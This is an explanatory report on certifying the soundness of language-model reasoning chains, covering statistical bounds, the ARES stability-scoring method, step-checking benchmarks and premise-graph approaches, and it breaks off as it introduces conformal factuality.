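# Certifying the reliability of language-model reasoning explanations and checking them against expert knowledge

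## What is a reasoning explanation, and what would it mean to certify one?

A reasoning explanation is the text in which a language model sets out the steps between a question and its answer. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain or "chain of thought", before giving an answer. People read these chains to check the answer and to find out why the model gave it. But some chains contain mistakes, some leave out what actually produced the answer, and some rely on evidence that a specialist in the subject would ignore.

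Certifying an explanation means attaching a proved statement about how often some property of it fails. Much of the statistics behind such statements is old, and most of it requires little beyond school mathematics. Choosing the property is harder, because "a good explanation" can mean at least five different things.

The chain is also part of the model's computation. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain that current architectures do a limited amount of computation in a single pass, so one pass is not enough for a problem that needs an unpredictable number of steps. Writing down partial results lets the model continue from them in later passes. This is a good reason to expect chains to improve answers, but a much weaker reason to treat the text as an accurate record of how the model reached an answer.

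### Claims, and a chain with three faults

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) treats a reasoning chain as a sequence of claims. A claim is one statement that a checker can judge by itself or from stated premises. Base claims come with the question or its context, and the model adds derived claims. A claim can be a short sentence or a whole theorem, and its size matters because the paper's checker cannot detect an error within a single claim.

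Their example, adapted from Lee and Hockenmaier's survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), is a school algebra problem. A fraction has numerator x and denominator 3x − 7, and it equals 2/5. These three facts are the base claims, and the task is to find x. Here are a correct chain and a faulty one.

| Step | Correct chain | Faulty chain | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | Ungrounded: the question gives 2/5 |
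| 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 9x − 20 | Invalid: 3 × 7 is 21 |
| 3 | x = 14 | x = 5 | Propagated error: right algebra, wrong starting equation |

The correct answer is easy to confirm, since 14/(42 − 7) = 14/35 = 2/5. In the faulty chain, step 1 is ungrounded because it conflicts with the context. Step 2 is invalid because it does not follow even from the miscopied equation, which would give 5x = 9x − 21 and so x = 21/4. Step 3 correctly derives 4x = 20 and x = 5 from the faulty equation 5x = 9x − 20, so anyone who compares each line only with the line above will accept it. You et al. warn that a language model asked to judge the whole chain at once can make the same mistake. To avoid this, their entailment stability score rates each claim only against earlier claims that have held up.

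A chain is sound when every derived claim is grounded in the context, validly inferred and not based on an earlier error. Whether a false claim is ungrounded or invalid can depend on the context. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The claim is ungrounded if the question gives the correct year, 1955, but invalid if earlier steps give only his birth year, 1879, and his age at death, 76.

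Outside algebra, premises rarely settle a claim with certainty. You and colleagues therefore use an entailment model, which returns the probability that a set of premises supports a claim. Suppose the premises are that Sarah put on her running shoes, that she stretched by the sidewalk, and that the sun was setting. An entailment model might give 0.85 to the claim that she is going for an evening run. The same premises give no support to the claim that Sarah lives in Philadelphia, though they don't contradict it. A claim is sound if its premises support it, and whether it is true also depends on the base claims, which You and colleagues take as given and leave to others to verify.

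### Five properties that come apart

The x = 5 chain is an easy case because the answer and the steps are both wrong. A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps, and answer accuracy misses this because it measures only whether the final answer is right. Suppose a model writes 5x = 6x + 14 and then x = 14. Each line has a sign error, but the two errors cancel, so a marker using an answer key would mark the answer correct.

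Models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, though how often depends a good deal on what counts as an error. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 chains from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It finds flawed reasoning, defined as a score below 0.8 on the paper's own scale, behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, instead measures how often flawed chains end in correct answers. Of the chains with at least one step that departs from the text, 49.5% do. In some of these the model falls back on memorised knowledge that happens to agree with the answer key, and in others it makes a mistake and corrects it a few lines later.

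Those corrected mistakes make the high figures look worse than they are. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classifies 24 chains that reached the right answer but contained a reasoning error. Eight of the errors were in exploratory passages or were corrected by the model, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two chains lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, about how the parameters of a violin model change when a mute is placed on the bridge, the model got the answer more or less by luck. Twenty-four chains are too few to establish a rate, and human raters disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where many of the harmless errors occurred. Still, "contains an error" and "has no valid argument" seem to be very different findings, and a certificate for one is of little use to someone who wanted the other.

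A chain of reasoning can also be sound when its answer is wrong. If the worksheet had misprinted 2/5 as 3/5, a model could reason flawlessly from the misprinted problem to x = 21/4, which would be the wrong answer to the exercise its author intended.

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a reader. The faulty chain is quite plausible because it is short and orderly, and it ends in a whole number, which looks more like a textbook answer than 21/4 does. A chain that jumps straight from the question to x = 14 is less persuasive, although its conclusion follows. Lee and Hockenmaier have a separate criterion, coherence, for such omissions.

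Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. The literature uses the word in two ways. As Lee and Hockenmaier note, many papers call a text faithful when it is consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to soundness. *GRACE* uses the word this way. Other papers mean an accurate account of the model's internal process. This report uses the second meaning because only that one is distinct from soundness. A model that has seen the exercise before might recall 14 and then write a sound derivation that played no part in the answer, which would make the explanation unfaithful. If the model instead worked from 3/5 and took 3 × 7 to be 20, the faulty chain is a faithful account of bad reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and propose testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing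 whether the answer changes with it.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) observes that people find models' explanations of themselves convincing, though it is unclear whether these explanations describe the models' behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that there is little reason to treat an explanation as introspection, because the model generates it by the same process as its prediction and has no access to information about that process. The paper also acknowledges that asking for an explanation may change the prediction, so the explanation can affect the answer without describing how the model reached it.

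The last of the five is expert alignment, the extent to which an explanation rests on the evidence and criteria that specialists use for the task. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To judge whether a patient will develop sepsis, an experienced clinician looks at factors such as advanced age and raised temperature, and gives little weight to the patient's demeanour. If a model correctly predicts sepsis from demeanour alone, and plausibly and faithfully reports doing so, its explanation still has low expert alignment. An explanation can also use expert criteria and support a wrong prediction. For example, clinicians recognise age as a criterion, but a 37-year-old judged to be at low risk because of their age may still develop sepsis.

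The idea of pursuing guarantees and expert checks together owes much to Eric Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who co-authored both You and colleagues' and Havaldar and colleagues' papers. In his 2025 workshop talk *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, Wong asked why specialists in other fields had largely stayed away from machine-learning interpretability after years of research. He argued that they do not know what to do with the explanations, whose exact meaning is often unclear and which do not match how experts think. Certified guarantees address the unclear meaning, and benchmarks of agreement with expert knowledge address the mismatch. Neither can replace the other. For example, a precise guarantee about demeanour would not make demeanour a good sign of sepsis.

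### What a certificate has to state

A certificate consists of a stated property of an output, a proved bound on how often that property fails, and the assumptions of the proof. A reader can interpret a certificate by identifying which property the bound covers, what is random in the failure probability, and what the proof assumes.

A teacher picks 100 chains at random from those a model writes for an algebra course, checks every step, and finds no unsound chain. Using a bound explained below, the teacher can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the model's chains for this course are unsound. The property being certified is soundness, and the randomness comes from which 100 chains the teacher picked. The certificate assumes that the picks were independent, that the model and the exercises stay the same, and that the teacher missed no errors.

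Now suppose the teacher had only compared final answers with a key. The arithmetic and the 3% would be the same, but the certificate would cover only the accuracy of the answers. Mistaking a guarantee about answers for one about explanations is probably the easiest misreading to make, because the percentage alone doesn't show what the teacher counted.

What a guarantee applies to also depends on what is random. The teacher's 3% describes a population of chains, not any particular one. You et al. prove a bound in which the only randomness comes from their checker's repeated sampling, so it applies to a single fixed chain, including the one that ends in x = 5. However, the bound covers only how accurately the sampling estimates a score that comes from an entailment model. If that model is poor, the score will be poor too, however precisely it is estimated.

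### Hoeffding's bound for averages

Many certificates rest on one of three statistical tools, and the simplest concerns averages. Take N independent measurements, each between 0 and 1, with the same true mean. Their average will miss that mean by some amount. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance of a large miss:

probability of a miss of ε or more ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

Here exp(y) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power y. With N = 150 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2 · exp(−3), or just under 0.1. So an average of 150 measurements lies within 0.1 of the true value at least 90% of the time, however the measurements are distributed within their range.

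Solving the formula for N gives the number of measurements needed for a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ, which is at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ln is the natural logarithm. When ε and δ are both 0.1, N must be at least 150. Halving ε to 0.05 raises this to 600, but cutting δ to 0.01 instead raises it only to 265, because δ is inside the logarithm.

The bound is practical for chains with many steps because making δ much smaller requires relatively few extra measurements. If ten averages must all be accurate at once, each can be allowed a tenth of the total failure probability, since the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. Ten averages with a joint δ of 0.1 therefore need 265 measurements each, the figure You and colleagues give for a chain of ten derived claims.

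### Split conformal calibration

Hoeffding's bound shows how accurate an average is, but the practical problem is often where to set a cut-off. Researchers use split conformal calibration for this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the method with a program that labels photographs. For each photograph, the program assigns every possible label a probability of unknown accuracy. The user sets aside a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. Each example gets a score, here one minus the probability the program gave to the true label, so a high score means a large error.

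With n calibration examples and a target error rate α, the user sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. For n = 99 and α = 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new photograph, the program lists every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. The list contains the true label with probability at least 90%.

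The proof ranks the new photograph's score together with the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new example from the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside). The score falls at or below the cut-off exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. The formula includes "+ 1" because the new example is ranked too. With 100 calibration examples, the rule picks the 91st score, because the 90th would give a probability of only 90/101, slightly below the 90% target. The calibration set needs at least 9 examples for a target error rate of 10%, and at least 99 for 1%.

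This argument holds even if the program performs poorly. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that purely random scores still give a valid guarantee, but the resulting lists of labels are too long to be useful.

The argument does require exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random examples as exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are random draws without replacement from a finite stack of worksheets, because every order is equally likely even though each draw affects the next. Calibrating the cut-off on school algebra and then using it on olympiad problems breaks the assumption, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

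Even under this assumption, the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets and future cases. A method could be right on every easy problem and only half of the hard ones, and still reach 90% if a fifth of the problems were hard. That figure would mislead someone with a hard problem. Better methods cannot remove this limit entirely. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that coverage for each individual case cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about the distribution. Coverage also varies between calibration sets. With 99 independent examples, it varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky user might get 85%.

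### The exact binomial bound

The teacher's 3% came from a still more elementary argument. Suppose a fraction p of all chains is unsound. The chance that n independently chosen chains are all sound is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would be very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against large values of p. Rule out every p for which the chance of a clean run falls below δ, and the largest survivor is

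1 − δ^(1/n)

With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.95%. For 95% confidence, it is approximately 3/n. When the sample contains errors, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing that many or fewer, and one error in 100 raises the limit to about 4.7%. Statisticians call the general version the Clopper–Pearson bound. They describe it as exact because it uses the binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of errors in n independent trials, without approximation.

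Hoeffding's bound also applies here, since an error rate is an average of zeros and ones. *COIN* (2025) proves both limits for question-answering models that may abstain (withhold an answer) when their uncertainty is too high. These one-sided 95% confidence limits for samples with no errors show that the exact bound is far tighter when errors are rare.

| Trials, all clean | Exact upper limit | Hoeffding's upper limit |
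|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.9% |

The exact bound works only for yes-or-no outcomes, so graded scores between 0 and 1 still need Hoeffding's bound or something like it.

Even the exact version needs many trials to bound the rate of very rare failures. Showing with 95% confidence that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 chains takes about 30,000 error-free trials, and somebody has to check each one. The lower limit is also uninformative when the sample contains no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson limits to the probability that a model produces harmful text, and in one experiment the sample contained none. The lower limit was therefore zero, which is a valid lower limit for any probability and so didn't show whether the model could produce such text.

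## How can a step be scored when the steps before it may be wrong?

The last line of the x = 5 chain follows from the line above it, so a checker can fault it only by refusing to use the line above as a premise. To do that, the checker must first judge the line above, and such judgments are rarely certain. You et al. built Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES) for this situation. ARES works through a chain from the start. To score each claim, it randomly selects earlier claims as premises, choosing better-supported ones more often, and averages the verdicts on the claim over many such selections.

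### Choosing the premises for a step

The strictest standard in the paper is hard soundness. Write C₁, …, Cₙ for the base claims, Cₙ₊₁, …, Cₙ₊ₘ for the m derived claims, and E(P, H) for the probability the entailment model gives to claim H on premises P. A chain is hard-sound if, for every k from 1 to m,

E((C₁, …, Cₙ₊ₖ₋₁), Cₙ₊ₖ) = 1

Under this definition, each claim rests on claims the model has already accepted with certainty, so there is no need to decide which premises to trust. But a single value of 0.99 breaks the condition, so Sarah's evening run, at 0.85, would fail. The definition also treats a chain with one slightly doubtful step the same as a chain that is wrong throughout.

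When earlier steps may be wrong, a step's score depends heavily on which claims the checker uses as premises. The method that You and colleagues call Entail-Prev uses every earlier claim, so it accepts x = 5 because the faulty equation is among the premises. Entail-Base excludes the faulty equation by using only the base claims, but the checker then has to derive each step directly from the question. For step 40 of a long derivation, that is close to solving the problem from scratch. Two older families of methods, ROSCOE and ReCEval, compare claims in pairs and so miss errors that show up only when several premises are combined. LLM-Judge shows a language model the whole chain and asks for a verdict on every step at once, so an early error can influence the verdicts on later steps.

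### Including doubtful claims at random

A small example shows what ARES does instead. Suppose the base claims are certain and support claim A with probability 0.8. The entailment model gives claim B a probability of 0.9 when A is among the premises and 0.1 when it is missing. ARES includes A 80% of the time, so B's score is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Claim C depends on B. It gets 0.95 with B among the premises and 0.05 without, whatever happens to A. ARES includes B 74% of the time, so C's score is

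0.74 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.05 = 0.716

Entail-Prev would have given C a score of 0.95, which would not have reflected the doubt about A two steps earlier. In the x = 5 chain, if the entailment model gives the faulty equation a probability of 0, that equation is never included in a selection. The model then judges x = 5 without the equation, and nothing else in the selection supports it.

In general, let α be a list of zeros and ones recording which earlier claims are in (1) and which are out (0), and let C(α) be the claims that are in. The stability score of the k-th derived claim is

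τₖ = Σ Pr[α] · E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ)

where the sum runs over every possible α. To find Pr[α], go through the claims in order and multiply. A base claim contributes its prior probability pᵢ if it is in and 1 − pᵢ if it is out. A derived claim contributes the entailment probability it gets from the claims already in, or one minus that probability if it is out.

The sum quickly becomes too long to compute. With five base claims, the tenth derived claim has 14 claims before it and therefore 16,384 possible sets of premises. ARES estimates the sum by sampling:

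1. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and work out the number of runs N from the formula in the next subsection.
2. At the start of each run, include each base claim with its prior probability. (You and colleagues used 0.95 for all of them.)
3. Ask the entailment model how strongly the claims included in this run support the first derived claim, and record the answer.
4. Include that derived claim in this run with a probability equal to the answer.
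5. Do the same for the next derived claim, using whatever premises the run now contains, and continue to the end of the chain.
6. After N runs, average the recorded answers for each derived claim. The average is the estimate of τₖ.

A claim whose estimate falls below a chosen threshold counts as an error.

The term "stability" comes from earlier work on feature attributions, which explain a model's prediction by picking out the parts of the input behind it, such as words or image regions. An attribution is stable if revealing more of the input leaves the prediction unchanged. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) proves relaxed versions of this property for models whose output changes only gradually as features are masked, and gives a smoothing method that turns any classifier into such a model. A 2025 successor by Jin, Xue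 and colleagues certifies stability by sampling. A post on the research group's blog, DebugML, presents ARES as an extension of that idea, with claims in place of features and the entailment model in place of the classifier.

### What the theorem guarantees

The number of runs comes from applying Hoeffding's bound to each of the m derived claims and adding up the failure probabilities. (The addition is valid even though steps within a run depend on each other.) Requiring 2m · exp(−2Nε²) ≤ δ and solving for N gives

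N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

With ten steps and ε = δ = 0.1, this is ln(200)/0.02 = 264.9, which rounds up to the 265 runs mentioned earlier. Fifty steps need only 346 runs. The formula on DebugML omits m because it covers a single claim.

Under the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within ε of the score the same entailment model would produce if all the premise sets were evaluated. This limits only the sampling error. If an entailment model returns 1 for every question, the theorem still holds: every τₖ is 1, every estimate equals the model's exact score, and the chain ending in x = 5 passes with perfect scores. The paper's title refers to "soundness guarantees", which is more than the theorem provides, although You and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that a badly calibrated entailment model can make the scores unreliable.

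The threshold has no guarantee either. You et al. choose the value that works best on labelled examples, which is sensible for comparing methods but puts no bound on how often a step that scores above the threshold is wrong.

In these experiments, the entailment model is a language model that picks one of seven labels, and the program converts "Very Likely" to 1.0, "Likely" to 0.8, "Neutral" to 0.5 and so on down to 0 for "Very Unlikely". These values are conventions, not measured frequencies, and they can matter a lot in long chains. If a checker labels each step of a correct ten-step chain "Likely" given the step before, and "Very Unlikely" without it, the last step scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Converting "Very Likely" to exactly 1 avoids this decay but treats a very likely claim as certain.

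Because ARES deliberately leaves premises out, it also needs an entailment model that can detect when one is missing, which language models don't do reliably. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested model judges on chains with a contradiction, a fabrication or an omitted premise. In five repeated calls per chain, the judge caught the contradictions every time but caught only 42% of the omissions even once. At the same 20% false-alarm rate, detection of omissions rose from 31% with a generic prompt to 79% with one that listed the types of error. In the worked example, a model that fails to detect that A is missing and gives B 0.9 regardless would raise B's score from 0.74 to 0.9, the same score that Entail-Prev gives with much less computation.

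### How well ARES detects errors

You et al. tested ARES on four datasets. PRMBench contains mathematical solutions, some with errors inserted, and DeltaBench contains much longer reasoning chains. They built the other two datasets themselves to contain propagated errors. In ClaimTrees, a chain applies abstract rules such as "from VD derive H3" to a starting fact, but one of the rules it uses is missing from the context. CaptainCookRecipes similarly uses cooking instructions with an ingredient removed. In both, every step that depends on the missing item counts as unsound.

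The measure is Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsound and sound steps. For unsound steps, F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are errors with the share of errors that are flagged. Giving every step the same verdict scores about 0.33 when sound and unsound steps are equally common. The entailment model was either GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, or Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

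| Dataset | Entailment model | ARES | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.643 (LLM-Judge) |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.699 (Entail-Prev) |
| ClaimTrees | GPT-4o-mini | 0.903 | 0.628 (LLM-Judge) |
| CaptainCookRecipes | GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.589 (Entail-Base) |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.675 (LLM-Judge) |
| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.579 (Entail-Base) |
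| ClaimTrees | Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 0.521 (Entail-Base) |
| CaptainCookRecipes | Qwen3-4B | 0.517 | 0.601 (a ROSCOE method) |

ARES has the highest score in four of the eight settings, and its lead on DeltaBench is well within the variation between test splits. The 72.1% reported in the abstract is its average across datasets with GPT-4o-mini alone, about 8 points above the average of the best rival on each dataset. With Qwen3-4B, both averages are 59.4%. This comparison is hard on ARES, since no single rival is best on every dataset, but it shows how much the results depend on the entailment model. You et al. found that Qwen3-4B often accepted whatever claim came next, and averaging over premise sets can't correct that.

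ARES's large advantage is on ClaimTrees, and one chain shows why. The seventh step uses a rule from AZ to SG that doesn't exist, and the eighth correctly applies a real rule to SG. Entail-Prev scores the seventh step 0 but the eighth 1, because it takes SG as a premise when scoring the eighth. ARES scores both 0. The gap widens as chains get longer, as these Macro-F1 scores for GPT-4o-mini show. ARES always includes every base claim here, which worked slightly better than the default of 95%.

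| Steps in chain | ARES | LLM-Judge | Entail-Prev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.803 | 0.673 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.750 | 0.538 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.586 | 0.440 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.482 | 0.387 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.385 | 0.340 |

This is strong evidence that the method works as intended, but weaker evidence about real reasoning, because each ClaimTrees step is a single rule application that even a small model can check, and the labels follow the same definition of soundness that ARES implements. When You and colleagues inserted false steps that no later step used, LLM-Judge and Entail-Prev did about as well as ARES, with scores of 0.97 or more. They say that error propagation is limited in natural chains and that annotators don't always mark it, which would explain why Entail-Prev nearly matches ARES on DeltaBench.

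They also tried a process reward model, a verifier trained on step-by-step correctness labels, as the entailment model. On ten-step ClaimTrees, the process reward model scored 0.594 by itself and 0.733 with ARES. But Entail-Prev with the same model reached 0.715, so most of the gain came from presenting the claims as premises and a hypothesis. On PRMBench, the process reward model did slightly better by itself.

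You and colleagues also tested whether the scores help to choose between answers. Given a correct PRMBench solution and its corrupted version, each method had to give the correct one the higher score. When the scores of all steps were averaged, Entail-Prev chose correctly 79% of the time and ARES 73%. When only the final steps were compared, ARES chose correctly 66% of the time and no other method exceeded 31%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the other methods' figures are strangely low. They probably gave both final steps the same score, with ties counted as failures, because the last step of a corrupted solution usually does follow from the step before it. Still, for choosing the better solution, averaging Entail-Prev's scores worked at least as well as using ARES.

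ARES needs fewer calls to the entailment model than the bound suggests. Ten steps at 265 runs each would take 2,650 calls, but many runs contain identical premises and can share one result. The experiments needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number. If the entailment model returns only 0 or 1 and every base claim is always included, one call per step is enough.

Using fewer runs also did little harm to error detection. Loosening ε from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the runs for a ten-step chain from 265 to 17. Macro-F1 fell from 0.640 to 0.595 on PRMBench and from 0.708 to 0.687 on DeltaBench, and it hardly changed on the other two datasets. At ε = 0.4, however, an estimate of 0.5 guarantees only that the true score is between 0.1 and 0.9. A user who wants error detection but doesn't need a tight certificate can therefore use far fewer runs.

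### How well current models find faulty steps

The ARES experiments by You and colleagues used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B, and stronger models are much better at checking steps. The clearest evidence comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for which mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models wrote to competition mathematics problems. Like ARES, it counts a step as wrong if it inherits an earlier error. It scores checkers by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of their accuracy on correct steps and their accuracy on incorrect ones, so a checker that approves everything scores zero. GPT-5 scored 85.8, while GPT-4.1, released the same year, scored only 24.7. The process reward model from the ARES experiments scored 42.4. Weak checkers failed mainly by marking nearly every step as correct.

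University-level proofs are harder. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had annotated. Two other benchmarks cover agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as web browsers. Models label each step in *AgentProcessBench* (2026) and name the decisive mistake in a failed run in *CatchBench* (2026). The table gives the best result on each task, as balanced F1 for the mathematics and accuracy for the agents.

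| Source | Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Label every step | GPT-5 | 85.8 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Find the first error | GPT-5 | 69.7 |
| Kong and colleagues | Accept or reject a proof | GPT-5.5 | 76.0 |
| Kong and colleagues | The same, with matching reasons and error location | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.1 |
| *AgentProcessBench* | Label every step | Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6 |
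| *AgentProcessBench* | Find the first error | Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8 |
| *CatchBench* | Name the decisive mistake | GPT-5.5 | 45.2 |

Some of these figures understate what the models can do. Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which an automatic checker's verdict varied between attempts, so easy cases are missing. *CatchBench* limited each step to 1,500 characters, which truncated about a quarter of them.

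In a method like ARES, the kind of mistake the entailment model makes matters as well as its score, because wrongly accepting a step adds a false claim to the premises of every later step. In Kong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 79% and rejected 73%. Opus 4.8 would therefore be the worse entailment model, even though it would score higher on a test made up mainly of valid proofs.

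Newer models have since overtaken all of these. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra to locate errors in failed solutions, and a second OpenAI model confirmed 42 of 48 sampled locations as real errors. This is encouraging, but it measures agreement between two models from the same company and does not cover the errors GPT-6 Astra missed.

It is unclear how much ARES would improve a checker of this quality. A stronger model should give better entailment probabilities, which ARES relies on. But it may also be better at ignoring earlier errors on its own, which would reduce the benefit of adding ARES.

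### Judging a step only from the steps it uses

ARES gives the entailment model every claim that survives in a run, relevant or not. An alternative is to identify which earlier steps a given step uses and show the checker only those. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define a step's premises so that a checker can verify the step from them alone, but not if any one of them is removed. In the x = 5 chain, the only premise of the last step is 5x = 9x − 20.

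The method asks a language model to list the premises of each step, which turns the chain into a graph. The model then checks each step by itself for calculation mistakes and against its premises for logical inconsistencies. Finally, a program follows the links and marks a step as an "accumulation error", another term for a propagated error, if the step is valid but one of its premises is wrong.

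Finding premises was the easy part. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 94% of them when asked for the whole list at once. Asking about each pair of steps separately took far more calls and produced many false links, since the models tended to count a premise of a premise as a direct premise. Missing a link is worse than adding a false one, because the step then appears to lack support, or an error in an earlier step isn't carried forward to it.

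The links helped most with accumulation errors, which models were worst at recognising. In grade-school solutions with wrong final answers, GPT-4o recognised only 13.2% of these errors when it saw all the earlier steps. When it saw only the premises, it recognised 44.9%, so it still missed more than half. Its accuracy on errors that originated in the step itself rose from 48.2% to 55.1%, while its accuracy on correct steps fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.2%. Another model, o1-preview, produced the labels, and when two of the authors checked a sample of 71, they disagreed with five of its error labels.

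Mukherjee and colleagues also compared natural errors with errors that GPT-4o had inserted into correct solutions. With premise links, GPT-4o correctly classified 86.7% of steps in the grade-school chains with inserted errors, but only 65.2% in those with natural errors. PRMBench consists of inserted errors, so its scores probably overstate how well every method, including ARES, detects natural errors.

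You et al. call this approach to propagated errors brittle. Each verdict is yes or no, so wrongly flagging one early step also flags every step that depends on it, whereas ARES would lower the scores of those later steps in proportion to the doubt about the early one. However, premise links help a reader find the error by showing, for example, that step 7 fails because of step 3, which a score of 0.21 would not show.

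Several later methods use the same idea. *NCV* (2025) splits steps into single assertions and checks each against the problem and the assertions already verified, so it resembles ARES without the random sampling. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) builds a tree of premises so that users can trace how an error spreads, and passes the linked steps to a logic solver. Methods that delete unsupported steps with a guaranteed error rate also start from a graph showing which claims follow from others.

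The most developed version is for mathematical proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has a language model rewrite a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary prose. The model then checks each module, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. Those results have their own modules, so an error shows up in the module where it occurs and the others can pass. The rewriting may change the proof, so an optional loop compares the rewrite with the original and repairs differences.

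They repeated the procedure eight times with GPT-5.4 mini and flagged a step if any run flagged it. This found around 90% of the faulty steps in the Hard2Verify solutions. Giving the same model the whole proof eight times found about as many but raised more false alarms. Splitting proofs into modules helped more on 100 research papers with 109 known errors, where the whole-proof method missed considerably more errors than the modular one. Splitting seems to help mainly when the proof is long.

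### Should later steps affect the score?

In both agent and competition benchmarks, models label steps fairly well but are much worse at finding where the errors began. Some researchers attribute this weakness to checking each step only against the steps before it. ARES, a method by You and colleagues, does this by design, because it requires that later steps not affect an earlier step's score.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loses information, because a mistake can look acceptable when it is made and become visible only through its consequences. If the model with the faulty chain had gone on to substitute x = 5 into the original fraction, it would have got 5/8 instead of 2/5, and a reader would have known that something earlier was wrong. The paper's method therefore checks both whether the earlier steps support each step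 and whether that step supports the next one. Where the two checks disagree, the method looks more closely and then searches for the step that best explains the failure.

They prove that no rule based only on the answers to the first question can always find the earliest point where either test fails. The theorem is correct but proves less than it may seem to, because when a step follows from what came before and the next step doesn't follow from it, the fault may well lie in the next step. Wang and colleagues accept that a mismatch doesn't show which of the two steps is wrong. With a perfect entailment model, later steps would add nothing, because whether a claim is sound depends only on the claims before it. Later steps are useful because real entailment models miss things, but they can also mislead, since x = 5 agrees with the faulty equation it came from.

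Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, train a process reward model that reads the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step, and the later steps. In their analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases where the model identified the wrong step as the error from 37.6% to 15.7%. The overall gains are less striking. The 4-billion-parameter version scores 74.3 on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a mathematical solution, which equals the score of an earlier 7-billion-parameter model but is well below the 87.9 of o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

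Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in locating errors to exploratory steps, where a model tries an idea, sees that it fails and turns back. A checker that reads only forwards reports the abandoned idea as the first error. Whether it is an error depends on what the user wants to know. If they are checking whether the final conclusion has support, ARES can give the abandoned idea a low score without harm, because a low-scoring claim rarely becomes a premise and the steps after the model turns back don't need it. But the low score misleads a user who is trying to find where the solution went wrong.

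## How can unsupported steps be removed at a guaranteed error rate?

The ARES cut-off does not guarantee a limit on how often the claims that pass it are wrong. Split conformal calibration can provide such a limit. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to delete doubtful claims from a model's response, a method called conformal factuality.

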